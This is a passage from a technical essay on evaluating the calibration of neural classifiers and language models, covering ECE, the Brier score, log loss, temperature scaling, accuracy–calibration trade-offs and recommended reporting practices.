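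Within each pair, however, the base model also has the better Brier score, so the tuned models' additional correct answers did not make up for their overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe ECE and the Brier score as covering all four options. But the tuned Gemma 3 4B's figure is 0.381, and at 57% accuracy an average over four options could not exceed about 0.36. The reported figures are more consistent with scoring only the top answer.

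Underfitting is one possible explanation for the base models' lower MMLU scores, but these results don't particularly support it. Tuning adds data that may teach a model facts, but it also trains the model to answer questions. A base model may therefore score lower because it fails to produce answers it has already learned.

Part of the overconfidence is unrelated to what the models know. In a further experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability the models gave to the answer being true. That probability was 16 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. ECE was also 0.098 higher, although the questions, answers and weights were the same.

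## Whether accuracy has to be given up for calibration

In many of the comparisons so far, such as those between early and late checkpoints, the model with the lower ECE was also less accurate. Accuracy often improves while calibration worsens as training goes on. It is a much stronger claim that this trade-off is necessary, meaning that no model can have both the higher accuracy and the lower ECE. Recalibration is the obvious test of that claim, because it tries to correct the more accurate model's probabilities without changing its answers.

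### Temperature scaling

Suppose a network gives K classes the raw scores z₁ to z_K. Temperature scaling divides them all by a positive number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The ratio of any two of the new probabilities is

qᵢ / qⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T).

If class i has the higher raw score, this ratio is above 1 for every positive T, so class i stays more probable than class j. The top answer on every item therefore stays the same, and so does accuracy. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it.

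The usual choice of T is the one that minimizes log loss on held-out data. Berta and colleagues search over 1/T instead of T because log loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of 1/T, and halving the search interval 30 times is enough to find the minimum. If the model gets every held-out item right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted model would be certain of every prediction. To prevent this, they mix the scaled probabilities with a distribution that gives every class equal probability, weighted by 1/(N + 1) for N held-out items.

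### A case with no trade-off at all

Berta and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which accuracy and confidence depend on two separate numbers. Half the items are "yes" and half are "no". Each item is a list of measurements drawn from a normal distribution, and the distributions for "yes" and "no" items have opposite centres and the same spread. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the measurements, s, and converts it to a probability of "yes" using 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

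The confidence level c is the standard deviation of the raw score within a class. The expertise level a is the distance between the average raw scores of the two classes, divided by c. Doubling all the weights doubles both c and that distance, so a stays the same.

The average "yes" item has a raw score of ca/2, which is a/2 standard deviations above zero. The classifier gets a "yes" item wrong if its score falls below zero, and the same holds in reverse for "no" items, so

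error rate = Φ(−a/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The confidence level has dropped out.

Calibration depends on both a and c. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at a score s shows that the true log-odds of "yes" are (a/c) × s, while the classifier's predicted log-odds are s. The two are equal for every item exactly when c = a. If c is larger than a, the classifier is overconfident, and dividing its scores by a temperature of c/a corrects this completely.

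The table applies these formulas to a weak classifier, a strong one, and the same strong one with weights that are too large.

| | Weak | Strong | Strong, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise level a | 0.51 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Confidence level c | 0.51 | 2.35 | 3.47 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 88% | 88% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | about 0.04 |
| Refinement error (Brier) | 0.235 | 0.087 | 0.087 |

The weak and strong classifiers have the same accuracies as models B and A, respectively, and both are perfectly calibrated. The overconfident classifier in the last column, like model A, is right on 88% of the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence, and dividing its logits by a temperature of 1.48 again corrects this. Its ECE is worse than the weak classifier's before this one division, but afterward it is equally well calibrated and still 28 points more accurate.

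Real networks only approximate this. If one class is more common than the other, the correction also needs an added constant. No single temperature can fix a network that is overconfident on some items and underconfident on others.

### Choosing the checkpoint after recalibration

Training changes a model's expertise and confidence at the same time, but the two need not reach their best values together. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, validation loss was lowest at a point where neither calibration error nor refinement error was at its minimum.

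Calibration error and refinement error don't always reach their minima in the same order. Berta and colleagues calculated both for logistic regression on the two-class problem above, while varying the penalty on large weights. When most of the measurements are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum first as the penalty shrinks, as it also does in their image classifiers. When a few good measurements are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error usually reaches its minimum first. Someone who saw only the second kind of problem would conclude that further training improves calibration but makes the model less informative.

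Their remedy follows from the theorem that refinement error is the loss left after the best recalibration. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation data and record the loss with that temperature applied. They keep the model from the epoch where this loss is lowest, along with its temperature.

The rule can change which checkpoint is chosen. Model A has a log loss of 0.405, or 0.367 after temperature scaling. Suppose an earlier checkpoint of the same network had a confidence of 0.87 on every item and an accuracy of 87%. Its log loss would be 0.386, and scaling could not improve it. We would therefore choose the earlier checkpoint if we compared ordinary validation loss, but Model A if we compared loss after scaling.

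In their logistic regression model, the rule lowers the final log loss by 2% in a typical example and by up to 25% when the two minima are far apart. They also tested it on real images, training each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs per run. The SVHN dataset consists of photographed house numbers. All figures in the table are test-set results after temperature scaling of the chosen checkpoint.

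| Network and test set | Checkpoint chosen by | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Validation loss | 94.6% | 0.161 | 0.006 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Loss after scaling | 95.1% | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Validation loss | 73.2% | 1.015 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Loss after scaling | 73.0% | 0.983 | 0.016 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Validation loss | 78.4% | 0.798 | 0.020 |
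| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Loss after scaling | 78.5% | 0.771 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Validation loss | 96.9% | 0.120 | 0.006 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Loss after scaling | 97.0% | 0.119 | 0.006 |

The stopping rule's gains are modest. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 makes about 50 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images at nearly the same ECE, but picking the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy gives the same 95.1% accuracy. The rule has a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, where its log loss is 0.983, against 1.001 for the checkpoint with the best accuracy. Temperature scaling affects calibration more than the stopping rule does, since every network in the table has an ECE of 0.02 or less however the checkpoint was chosen.

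Berta and colleagues ran the same comparison on 196 tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. For each dataset split, they tried 30 random training settings and used the stopping measure to choose both the settings and the epoch. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, choosing by loss after scaling lowered the final log loss in most cases and often improved accuracy too. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss, even after scaling. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to favour either rule. The benefit became clear at around 10,000 rows, which left 1,600 for validation.

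### Regularized networks gain less from recalibration

If developers can recalibrate afterwards, a low ECE right after training matters less than it seems. *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021) measured ECE before and after temperature scaling for ordinary training and three forms of regularization: label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on large raw scores. The experiments used a ResNet-32 for images and a small convolutional network for 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts on 20 topics. The table shows the results for ordinary training and focal loss.

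| Test set | Training | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| SVHN | Focal loss | 94.77% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.46% | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 87.84% | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 64.64% | 0.195 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 60.36% | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Ordinary | 72.85% | 0.208 | 0.031 |
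| 20 Newsgroups | Focal loss | 59.17% | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Focal loss has the lower ECE on all four datasets before scaling and the higher ECE on all four after it. The ECE differences after scaling are small, and on SVHN they are well within the spread between runs. The differences in accuracy are larger. On 20 Newsgroups, focal loss gave up almost 14 points of accuracy for a low ECE, while scaling the ordinary network gives a slightly lower ECE without losing that accuracy. The comparison even favours regularization in one respect, because the researchers chose its strength by ECE on the test data.

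Wang, Feng and Zhang attribute the smaller improvement to lost information about which items are hard. Their plots for CIFAR-10 show that the regularized networks were still overconfident on the items they were least sure of, even though the best temperatures were below 1, a sign of underconfidence overall. Adjusting confidence everywhere to correct one of these problems makes the other worse. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that most calibration methods either don't help detect wrong answers or make them harder to detect.

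The pattern has exceptions. On 20 Newsgroups, the penalty on raw scores gave an ECE of 0.027 after scaling, compared with 0.031 for ordinary training, and slightly higher accuracy.

Training directly for calibration can also give a lower ECE than recalibrating a trained network, with a small loss of accuracy. ECE is normally unusable as a training loss because an item's bin stays the same as its confidence moves within the bin, then changes abruptly at the boundary. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) lets each item belong partly to several bins, so that the error changes smoothly, and adds the result to the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-100, this cut ECE by 82% compared with an ordinary network, or by 70% compared with an ordinary network after rescaling. Accuracy fell by 0.7% of its value, or about half a percentage point for a network that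 is right 75% of the time.

They also report that the networks trained for calibration did better on test images that differ from the training images, for instance through blur or noise. A temperature fitted on clean images may be wrong for such data. This advantage is a reason to accept a small loss of accuracy where the data are likely to change and nobody can collect new labelled examples for recalibration. It is a much weaker reason to accept the losses in the focal-loss table.

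### Is there an accuracy threshold for language models?

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trade-off between accuracy and calibration becomes unavoidable above a certain accuracy. This threshold is the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below it, in the "calibratable regime", can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", must have an ECE greater than zero.

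The second half of this is true by definition, so the question is whether any model can be above the threshold. Some of their theorems assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities, and under that assumption no model can be above it. Replacing a model's stated probabilities with the observed frequencies removes its calibration error. This changes the top answer only where another option was right more often, so accuracy cannot fall. Even the most accurate model therefore has a version with zero ECE that is at least as accurate. The threshold can still describe what a particular training method achieves without recalibration, which is the best way to read their experiments.

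Xiao and colleagues started with four open models of seven or eight billion parameters that had been trained on human preferences and were overconfident. They fine-tuned each one on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 2,000 others from the same sources. In all four models, training only on the answers raised accuracy, by 1.4 to 4.0 points, and lowered ECE, from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07. Temperature scaling of the original models reduced ECE less, to between 0.06 and 0.11.

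Also training on the text of the questions raised accuracy much further. A second term in the loss is meant to keep ECE down by pulling the confidence in each bin towards that bin's accuracy. The table shows accuracy and ECE for different weights on this term.

| Model | Weight 0 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 1 | Weight 1.8 | Calibration term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 89.6%, 0.088 | 84.1%, 0.154 | 83.4%, 0.090 | 43.7%, 0.018 | 24.8%, 0.0002 |
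| Vicuna-7B | 83.2%, 0.122 | 73.2%, 0.162 | 60.2%, 0.047 | 38.8%, 0.105 | 22.9%, 0.013 |
| Olmo2-7B | 88.5%, 0.100 | 84.3%, 0.177 | 85.1%, 0.099 | 49.0%, 0.004 | 27.7%, 0.003 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.9%, 0.098 | 80.9%, 0.132 | 83.0%, 0.098 | 42.2%, 0.037 | 26.7%, 0.002 |

In the last column, training has produced another base-rate predictor, with accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The Llama model's ECE of 0.0002 is by far the lowest in the table.

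Xiao and colleagues recommend a weight of 1 as a balance between accuracy and calibration. The figures support this only for Vicuna, and there accuracy drops by 23 points. In the other three models, ECE is practically the same at weight 1 as at weight 0, while accuracy is 3 to 8 points lower. A weight of 0.4 made both measures worse in all four models.

Xiao and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the original models, not to those in the first column. Scaling the first-column models would have kept their accuracies of 83 to 91%. It is uncertain how far it would have lowered their ECE, because it left the original Llama model at 0.11. Without that test, the table shows only the trade-off produced by one training loss, and that trade-off is poor in most cases. The high accuracies are also specific to the training sources. On ARC-Challenge, the Llama model scored 79.9% with weight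 1 and 80.0% after the simpler training on answers alone.

### Comparing whole families of models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate models to be worse calibrated. The most recent families at the time, including the Vision Transformer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Earlier results from Guo and colleagues (2017) had suggested that accuracy and calibration conflict, in which case the most accurate models should have been among the worst calibrated.

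Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Longer pretraining had the same effect. Changing only a model's size therefore usually involved a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but switching to a better family could improve both. Under heavy image corruption, larger models were instead better calibrated within most families.

Part of the trend may come from how calibration error is measured. For one family of ResNets after temperature scaling, whether ECE rose or fell as accuracy increased depended on the number of bins. Binned ECE has an upward bias that is larger for less accurate models and grows with the number of bins, so using many bins makes these models look worse calibrated.

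In a 2026 fine-tuning result, a trade-off between two model sizes disappeared. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* tested two sizes of the Ministral 3 language model on its "likes" task, before and after fine-tuning with one pass through about 57,000 users' reactions to news comments.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 |
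| 8 billion parameters, before | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion parameters, after | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. After fine-tuning, it was more accurate and better calibrated. The chance that it gave a liked comment a higher probability of "like" than a disliked one also rose from 0.59 to 0.83. A single pass through the training data leaves little room for memorising examples, so the generalization gap was probably small, which would explain the low ECE. However, both models started from a very low level, and always predicting "like" would have been right about 61% of the time.

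### What calibration is worth in a decision

When one model is more accurate and another is better calibrated, which is preferable depends on how people use the probabilities. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can abstain for a fixed penalty instead of risking a larger penalty for a mistake. They compared two ResNets from one family, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network incurred a lower penalty overall at every abstention rate up to 70%, and the same was true in the other families they examined.

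Models A and B show when calibration does matter. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, so it is worth giving only if p is above L / (1 + L). The table shows the average earnings per item if the user treats each model's confidence as p and abstains whenever it is below this limit.

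| Cost of an error | Answer if confidence is above | Model A | A recalibrated | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 5, A's stated confidence of 0.95 and its true accuracy of 0.88 are both above the limit for answering, so its overconfidence does no harm. A's user gains 0.88 − 0.12 × 5 = 0.28 per item, while B's user abstains because 0.60 is below the limit. If the penalty is 10, the limit is 0.91, which lies between A's accuracy and its stated confidence. A's user then answers when abstaining would be better and loses 0.32 per item, so B is the better model. Recalibrating A removes the loss because its user then abstains too.

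A's overconfidence matters only when the penalty for an error is between about 7.3 and 19, where it can lead to losses of up to 1.40 per item. Recalibrated A earns at least as much as B at every penalty, and more whenever the penalty is below 7.3. Recalibrating A requires fitting one number. B is already calibrated, so it would have to get more answers right to earn A's 0.28 at a penalty of 5.

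## What to report so that a degraded model cannot win

Reporting accuracy next to ECE exposes model B but not the constant-confidence trick, which sets the confidence of every answer to the model's average accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge compared the trick with three standard recalibration methods on the same ImageNet classifier.

| Adjustment | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
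| None | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Histogram binning replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, which can change the order of the classes. It lowered ECE but also reduced accuracy by three points, so the harm is visible in the accuracy column. The constant-confidence classifier has the best accuracy and by far the lowest ECE, so anyone reading only those two columns would choose it. It also scored 0.002 on two other calibration measures, one with adaptive bins and one without bins, and only the log loss and the Brier score show that it is degraded.

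The trick would be harder to spot if it divided the leftover probability among the other classes in their original proportions instead of evenly. The even split alone adds about 1.03 to the log loss, and a proportional split would avoid much of that increase.

Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential calibration studies, including those by Guo et al. and Minderer et al., focus on accuracy and ECE in their main text. They don't dispute the findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

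### A proper score and its calibration term

The simplest addition is a proper score computed over all the classes, such as log loss. It can also catch the opposite fault, where accuracy is fine but the probabilities are very poor. Yasuno, Kobayashi and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models*, compared four ways of rescaling the inputs to a statistical model of how bridges deteriorate. They selected among them by accuracy and computing time, which led them to choose the Box–Cox transformation in three of ten cases. Where it worked at all, its accuracy was comparable to the others', but its log loss was usually 7 to 13 times worse. They now recommend checking log loss before accepting a faster method.

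Reporting both log loss and the Brier score is useful. Histogram binning and isotonic regression both have infinite log loss, which doesn't show how much information each method lost. Their Brier scores show that histogram binning degraded the predictions more.

Bayesian-LoRA's result on Winogrande-small also shows why one score isn't enough. Lin and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.9% and an ECE of 0.049, both the best of the nine methods. But its log loss is 0.79, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary adapter after temperature scaling and 0.693 for always giving each answer a probability of 50%. A few nearly certain mistakes could explain the high log loss. If the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.00001 on 2% of the items, those items would add 0.23 to the log loss but at most about 0.02 to ECE. The log loss may also have been computed differently. A Brier score would help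 distinguish these explanations.

A total score doesn't show whether a model lost points through miscalibration or missing information, so Chidambaram and Ge advise also reporting the calibration term of the same score. For log loss, the drop in loss after temperature scaling gives a rough estimate of this term. In the ImageNet table, the loss drops from 0.654 to 0.568, a difference of about 0.09, so temperature scaling can't remove most of the classifier's loss.

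The split is also useful during training. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) tracks both terms over a run in which validation loss rose entirely because of calibration error, while refinement error stayed fairly flat. Someone watching only the loss might conclude that the model was losing information, when it mainly needed recalibrating.

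The full calibration term is hard to estimate with many classes because it requires the true frequencies for every combination of class probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the term for the top answer alone is never larger than the full one, for both log loss and the Brier score. The top-answer term is therefore a safe lower bound, as long as the total score still covers every class.

### Reading a calibration-sharpness diagram

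Chidambaram and Ge also combine the total score and the calibration term in one picture, the calibration-sharpness diagram. The horizontal axis is confidence, and the diagram has four parts:

- A curve shows the accuracy of the answers at each confidence. It comes from a weighted average over answers with similar confidence, so it needs no bins.
- A dashed diagonal shows perfect calibration. Where the curve is below it, the model is overconfident.
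- A band around the curve shows the loss that remains at each confidence after subtracting the calibration term for the top answer. A wider band is worse.
- A density plot shows how often the model uses each confidence.

Model A would appear as a point at a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.88, below the diagonal, with a band 0.1056 wide. Model B would be on the diagonal at 0.60, with a band 0.24 wide. An ordinary reliability diagram plots only accuracy against confidence, so it would show B's point on the diagonal but not its wide band.

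The density plot prevents a different mistake, which is giving too much weight to calibration errors at confidences the model rarely outputs. In the ImageNet experiment, the reliability diagram made histogram binning look badly calibrated at confidences around 0.2. The density plot showed that it almost never gave such confidences, so the error there hardly mattered. Histogram binning's real weakness was the wide band elsewhere. The density plots also showed that temperature scaling had raised the classifier's confidences, so the original network was mostly underconfident.

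Recalibration changes the confidences of photographs, so two methods' bands at 0.8 may describe different photographs. The total score printed on each diagram is safer for choosing between methods. With more than two classes, the band also includes any miscalibration of the lower-ranked classes.

### The same recalibration for every method

A method can get a better log loss just because its temperature happens to be better. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) found a case where temperature scaling reversed the ranking of two methods. They averaged the predictions of several ImageNet networks, first on the original test images alone and then also over altered copies of each image. Adding the altered copies made the log loss worse without temperature scaling but better with it.

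Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare methods only by their log loss at the best temperature. On this measure, much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian image classifiers over ordinary ones disappeared. To avoid fitting and scoring on the same data, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half and score the methods on the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this five times and average the results.

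Comparing ECE without recalibration can be just as misleading. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ranked 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10 by ECE before and after temperature scaling. With 15 bins, Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.05, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), so a network's ECE before scaling barely predicted its rank afterwards.

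The ECE ranking after scaling was unreliable. The ranking with 15 bins had a correlation of 0.45 with the ranking with 100 bins, and only 0.09 with the ranking with 500 bins. After recalibration, ECE can therefore show that the remaining gaps are small, but log loss is a better basis for ranking.

This practice also makes temperature scaling a baseline that every new method has to beat. *JUCAL*, which recalibrates groups of networks with two fitted numbers instead of one, reduces log loss by up to 15% compared with the same groups after ordinary temperature scaling. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) plots log loss and ECE against compute on five question-answering datasets. In eight of the ten plots, no other method both used less compute and scored better than temperature scaling. On three of the five datasets, the set of methods that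 no other method beat on both compute and score depended on whether the score was log loss or ECE.

A report should give scores from both before and after recalibration, because recalibration isn't always available. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, point out that it needs extra labelled data, and that a fitted temperature doesn't carry over when developers train the model further for another task. In those situations, the scores before recalibration matter most.

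### Baseline rows and skill scores

A row for the base-rate predictor shows readers how a model that ignores the inputs would score. The row is still needed if a better calibration measure replaces ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) considers a forecaster who knows every true probability. Under the existing calibration measures, including the smooth calibration error, that forecaster can do no better than one who always states the average, and often does worse. In a finite sample, a forecaster who uses many different probabilities has more chances to be slightly off by luck.

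The base-rate row also gives a natural scale for proper scores:

skill = 1 − (model's score / base-rate predictor's score).

A perfect model has a skill of 1 and the base-rate predictor has a skill of 0. On the Brier score, A's skill is 0.558 before recalibration and 0.578 after, and B's is 0.04 both before and after.

Skill is especially useful for rare events. If 1% of items are "yes", always predicting 0.01 gives a Brier score of 0.0099. A model that scores 0.0090 has a skill of only 0.09, even though its Brier score looks excellent on its own. But an overconfident model can have negative skill even if its answers are informative, so skill should be calculated after recalibration.

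With many classes, the base-rate row is too easy to beat. For 1,000 equally common classes, its log loss is 6.91, so even the constant-confidence ImageNet classifier has a skill of 0.79. A second row should therefore show the result of giving all the model's own answers the same confidence. If a method can't beat that row after recalibration, there is no evidence that varying its confidences has helped.

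Random confidences are a much weaker baseline. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a row that draws each confidence evenly from between 0 and 1, and derives its expected squared error as

1/3 − m + m² + v,

where m and v are the mean and variance of the quantities being predicted. Always stating m would give an error of v, so the random row is worse by (m − ½)² + 1/12, which is at least 0.083. If the outcomes are simply right or wrong, the random row always scores 1/3. For a model with 88% accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.88 scores 0.106. A method that scored 0.20 would beat the random row comfortably and still be almost twice as bad as a constant.

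The baseline for skill must also come from the true labels, not from each model's record of right and wrong answers. Otherwise A's skill would be −0.05 and B's 0, so B would again score higher. Open-ended answers may have no labels other than right and wrong, in which case the models have no such shared baseline. Accuracy and the curves described next are more useful there.

### Ranking answers by confidence

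*CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score for language models, because confidence can be calibrated on average without separating right answers from wrong ones. For the classifier with 500 easy items and 500 hard ones, AUROC is 0.76 when confidence is 0.99 on the easy items and 0.77 on the hard ones, but 0.5 when every confidence is 0.88. AUROC therefore detects the constant-confidence trick even if someone has handled the leftover probabilities carefully.

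AUROC is less suitable for choosing between models because it depends on which answers each model gets wrong. Ashukha and colleagues argue that different models' scores aren't comparable at all. Delong and Wüthrich raise a related objection to the area under the curve as a general measure of how well models separate outcomes. They argue that it can mislead model selection because it weights errors differently for each model, depending on that model's predictions.

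An error-versus-coverage curve avoids much of this difficulty. It shows the error rate among accepted answers as coverage, the share of answers accepted, grows to 100%, starting with the answers the model is most confident about. The easy-and-hard classifier has a 1% error rate at half coverage and 12% at full coverage. If it gave every answer the same confidence, its error rate would be about 12% at every level of coverage. Models A and B also have flat curves, at 12% and 40%, which show the difference in accuracy that AUROC misses by scoring both at 0.5.

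Ashukha and colleagues recommend putting the share of answers rejected on the horizontal axis instead of a confidence threshold, because an overconfident model has more answers above any given threshold. The curve still can't show whether answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time, since squaring every confidence would leave the curve unchanged.

### Comparing methods at matched accuracy

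Many methods have a setting that controls how strongly they lower confidence. Reporting results at only one setting can make a method look better calibrated just because that setting is stronger. Plotting accuracy against ECE over a range of settings shows how much of the difference comes from the choice of setting.

Suppose method X reaches 90%, 88% and 84% accuracy with ECEs of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, while method Y reaches 91%, 89% and 86% with ECEs of 0.07, 0.035 and 0.03. X has the lowest ECE overall, but only at its lowest accuracy. At 88% accuracy, X has an ECE of 0.04, while linear interpolation between Y's settings at 89% and 86% gives about 0.033, so Y is better for anyone who needs that accuracy.

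Plots of accuracy against ECE often highlight the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Being on the frontier is weak evidence of quality. Model B is on it when compared with A because B's ECE is zero, the lowest possible value, and a base-rate predictor can be on it for the same reason. Once A is recalibrated, it also has an ECE of zero and is more accurate, so B drops off the frontier. Plots should therefore include recalibrated versions of the models.

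The points can also come from varying something other than regularization, such as the training epoch or the prompt. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues plot error rate against ECE at every epoch, which shows whether a good final result depended on stopping at a lucky epoch. *COM-BOM* (2025) varies the worked examples in a language model's prompt. Searching for the lowest ECE alone produced prompts that gave less accurate answers, and searching for accuracy alone often worsened calibration.

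The range of accuracies also matters. Among Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have lower ECE. This pattern disappeared across the full set of networks, some of which were less than half as accurate. Someone who studied only strong networks could conclude that low ECE indicates high accuracy, and so miss an underfitted network.

### A preset limit on lost accuracy

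Another option is to decide in advance how much a calibration method may reduce performance. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds such a limit into its method, which adds random noise to a trained adapter's weights and searches for the largest noise level that keeps the change in performance within the limit. The limit is a relative change of 0.3% in log loss or 1% in accuracy.

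This method cut ECE by 47 to 59% on six tasks when applied, with the log-loss limit, to the mean weights of BLoB adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy changed by between −0.20 and +0.73 points, and log loss improved on every task. Shi and colleagues contrast their method with stopping training early, which also reduces overconfidence but typically makes the model perform worse.

In their experiments, Shi and colleagues usually check the limit on training data, so it offers less protection than it seems to. An overfitted adapter may tolerate a lot of noise before its training performance changes, and they suggest a looser limit in that case. The accuracy loss could be larger on new data than on training data, so it needs a separate check.

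That check requires a large test set. If one of two models is right and the other wrong on 10% of the items, the standard error of their accuracy difference is about one percentage point with 1,000 items, which makes a one-point limit hard to enforce. With 10,000 items, it falls to about 0.3 points.

Even a well-tested accuracy limit misses some damage. The constant-confidence trick doesn't lower accuracy. Focal loss lowered accuracy on the CUB-200 birds by 0.85 points, so it would pass a one-point limit despite its worse Brier score and AUROC. A limit on the rise in a proper score, measured on held-out data, would catch both.

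### Combined scores and their weights

It is tempting to merge accuracy and ECE into a single number. Tao and colleagues propose the Harmonic Calibration Score,

HCS = (1 + β) × accuracy × (1 − ECE) / (β × accuracy + 1 − ECE),

where a larger β puts more weight on calibration. They introduced it because the network with the lowest ECE may have unsatisfactory accuracy. With β = 1, model A scores 0.90 and model B 0.75, which is a sensible order.

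The choice of β can change which network scores higher, though. On the 20 Newsgroups posts, Wang, Feng and Zhang's ordinary network was almost 14 points more accurate than the focal-loss one but had a much higher ECE. The ordinary network scores higher with β = 1, by 0.76 to 0.73, but the focal-loss network scores higher with β = 2, by 0.80 to 0.77. The data can't settle which β is right, but there is no need to choose here because temperature scaling removes most of the ordinary network's ECE.

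The score also has the same blind spot as the metrics it combines. In the ImageNet experiment, the score at β = 1 is 0.88 for the original classifier, 0.91 after temperature scaling and 0.92 with constant confidence. Constant confidence also scores highest at every other positive β.

*COM-BOM* uses a different summary, hypervolume, which is the area between the Pareto frontier and a chosen reference point. With its reference point of 0% accuracy and an ECE of 1, a single model's area is accuracy × (1 − ECE), which is 0.82 for A and 0.60 for B. Moving the reference point to 50% accuracy and an ECE of 0.08 would reverse the ranking, with 0.0038 for A and 0.0080 for B, because the choice of reference point implicitly sets how much accuracy counts relative to calibration.

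Yasuno and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting every unbeaten method and leaving the trade-off to the user. When a single number is unavoidable, a recalibrated proper score is better than a mixture of accuracy and ECE because it has no adjustable weight. The choice between log loss and the Brier score still affects how heavily confident mistakes count.

### Why ECE should stay in the table

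ECE is still needed alongside these additions because it gives the average error in the stated confidences, in the same units as the probabilities. None of the additions directly shows whether a user can trust a stated confidence.

This matters most when a system acts on a fixed threshold, as in the earlier example of abstaining when confidence is too low. Lin and colleagues mention another such use, passing uncertain questions to a larger model. If the user can instead choose the threshold from past results, the ranking of the answers by confidence matters more than the exact confidence values.

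Reporting mean confidence next to accuracy also helps, because ECE has no sign. Two models with 88% accuracy could both have an ECE of 0.07, but a mean confidence of 0.95 points to overconfidence and one of 0.81 to underconfidence.

There is no agreed cut-off for a good ECE. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues call a model acceptably calibrated for less critical tasks if its ECE is below 0.10, and well calibrated if it is close to zero. Model B and the base-rate predictor would meet both criteria.

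### A reporting table

The table below applies these practices to the running examples, assuming that all items are yes-or-no questions and half the answers are "yes". "Recalibrated" means after the best adjustment of the model's probabilities. A real study would fit this adjustment on separate held-out data.

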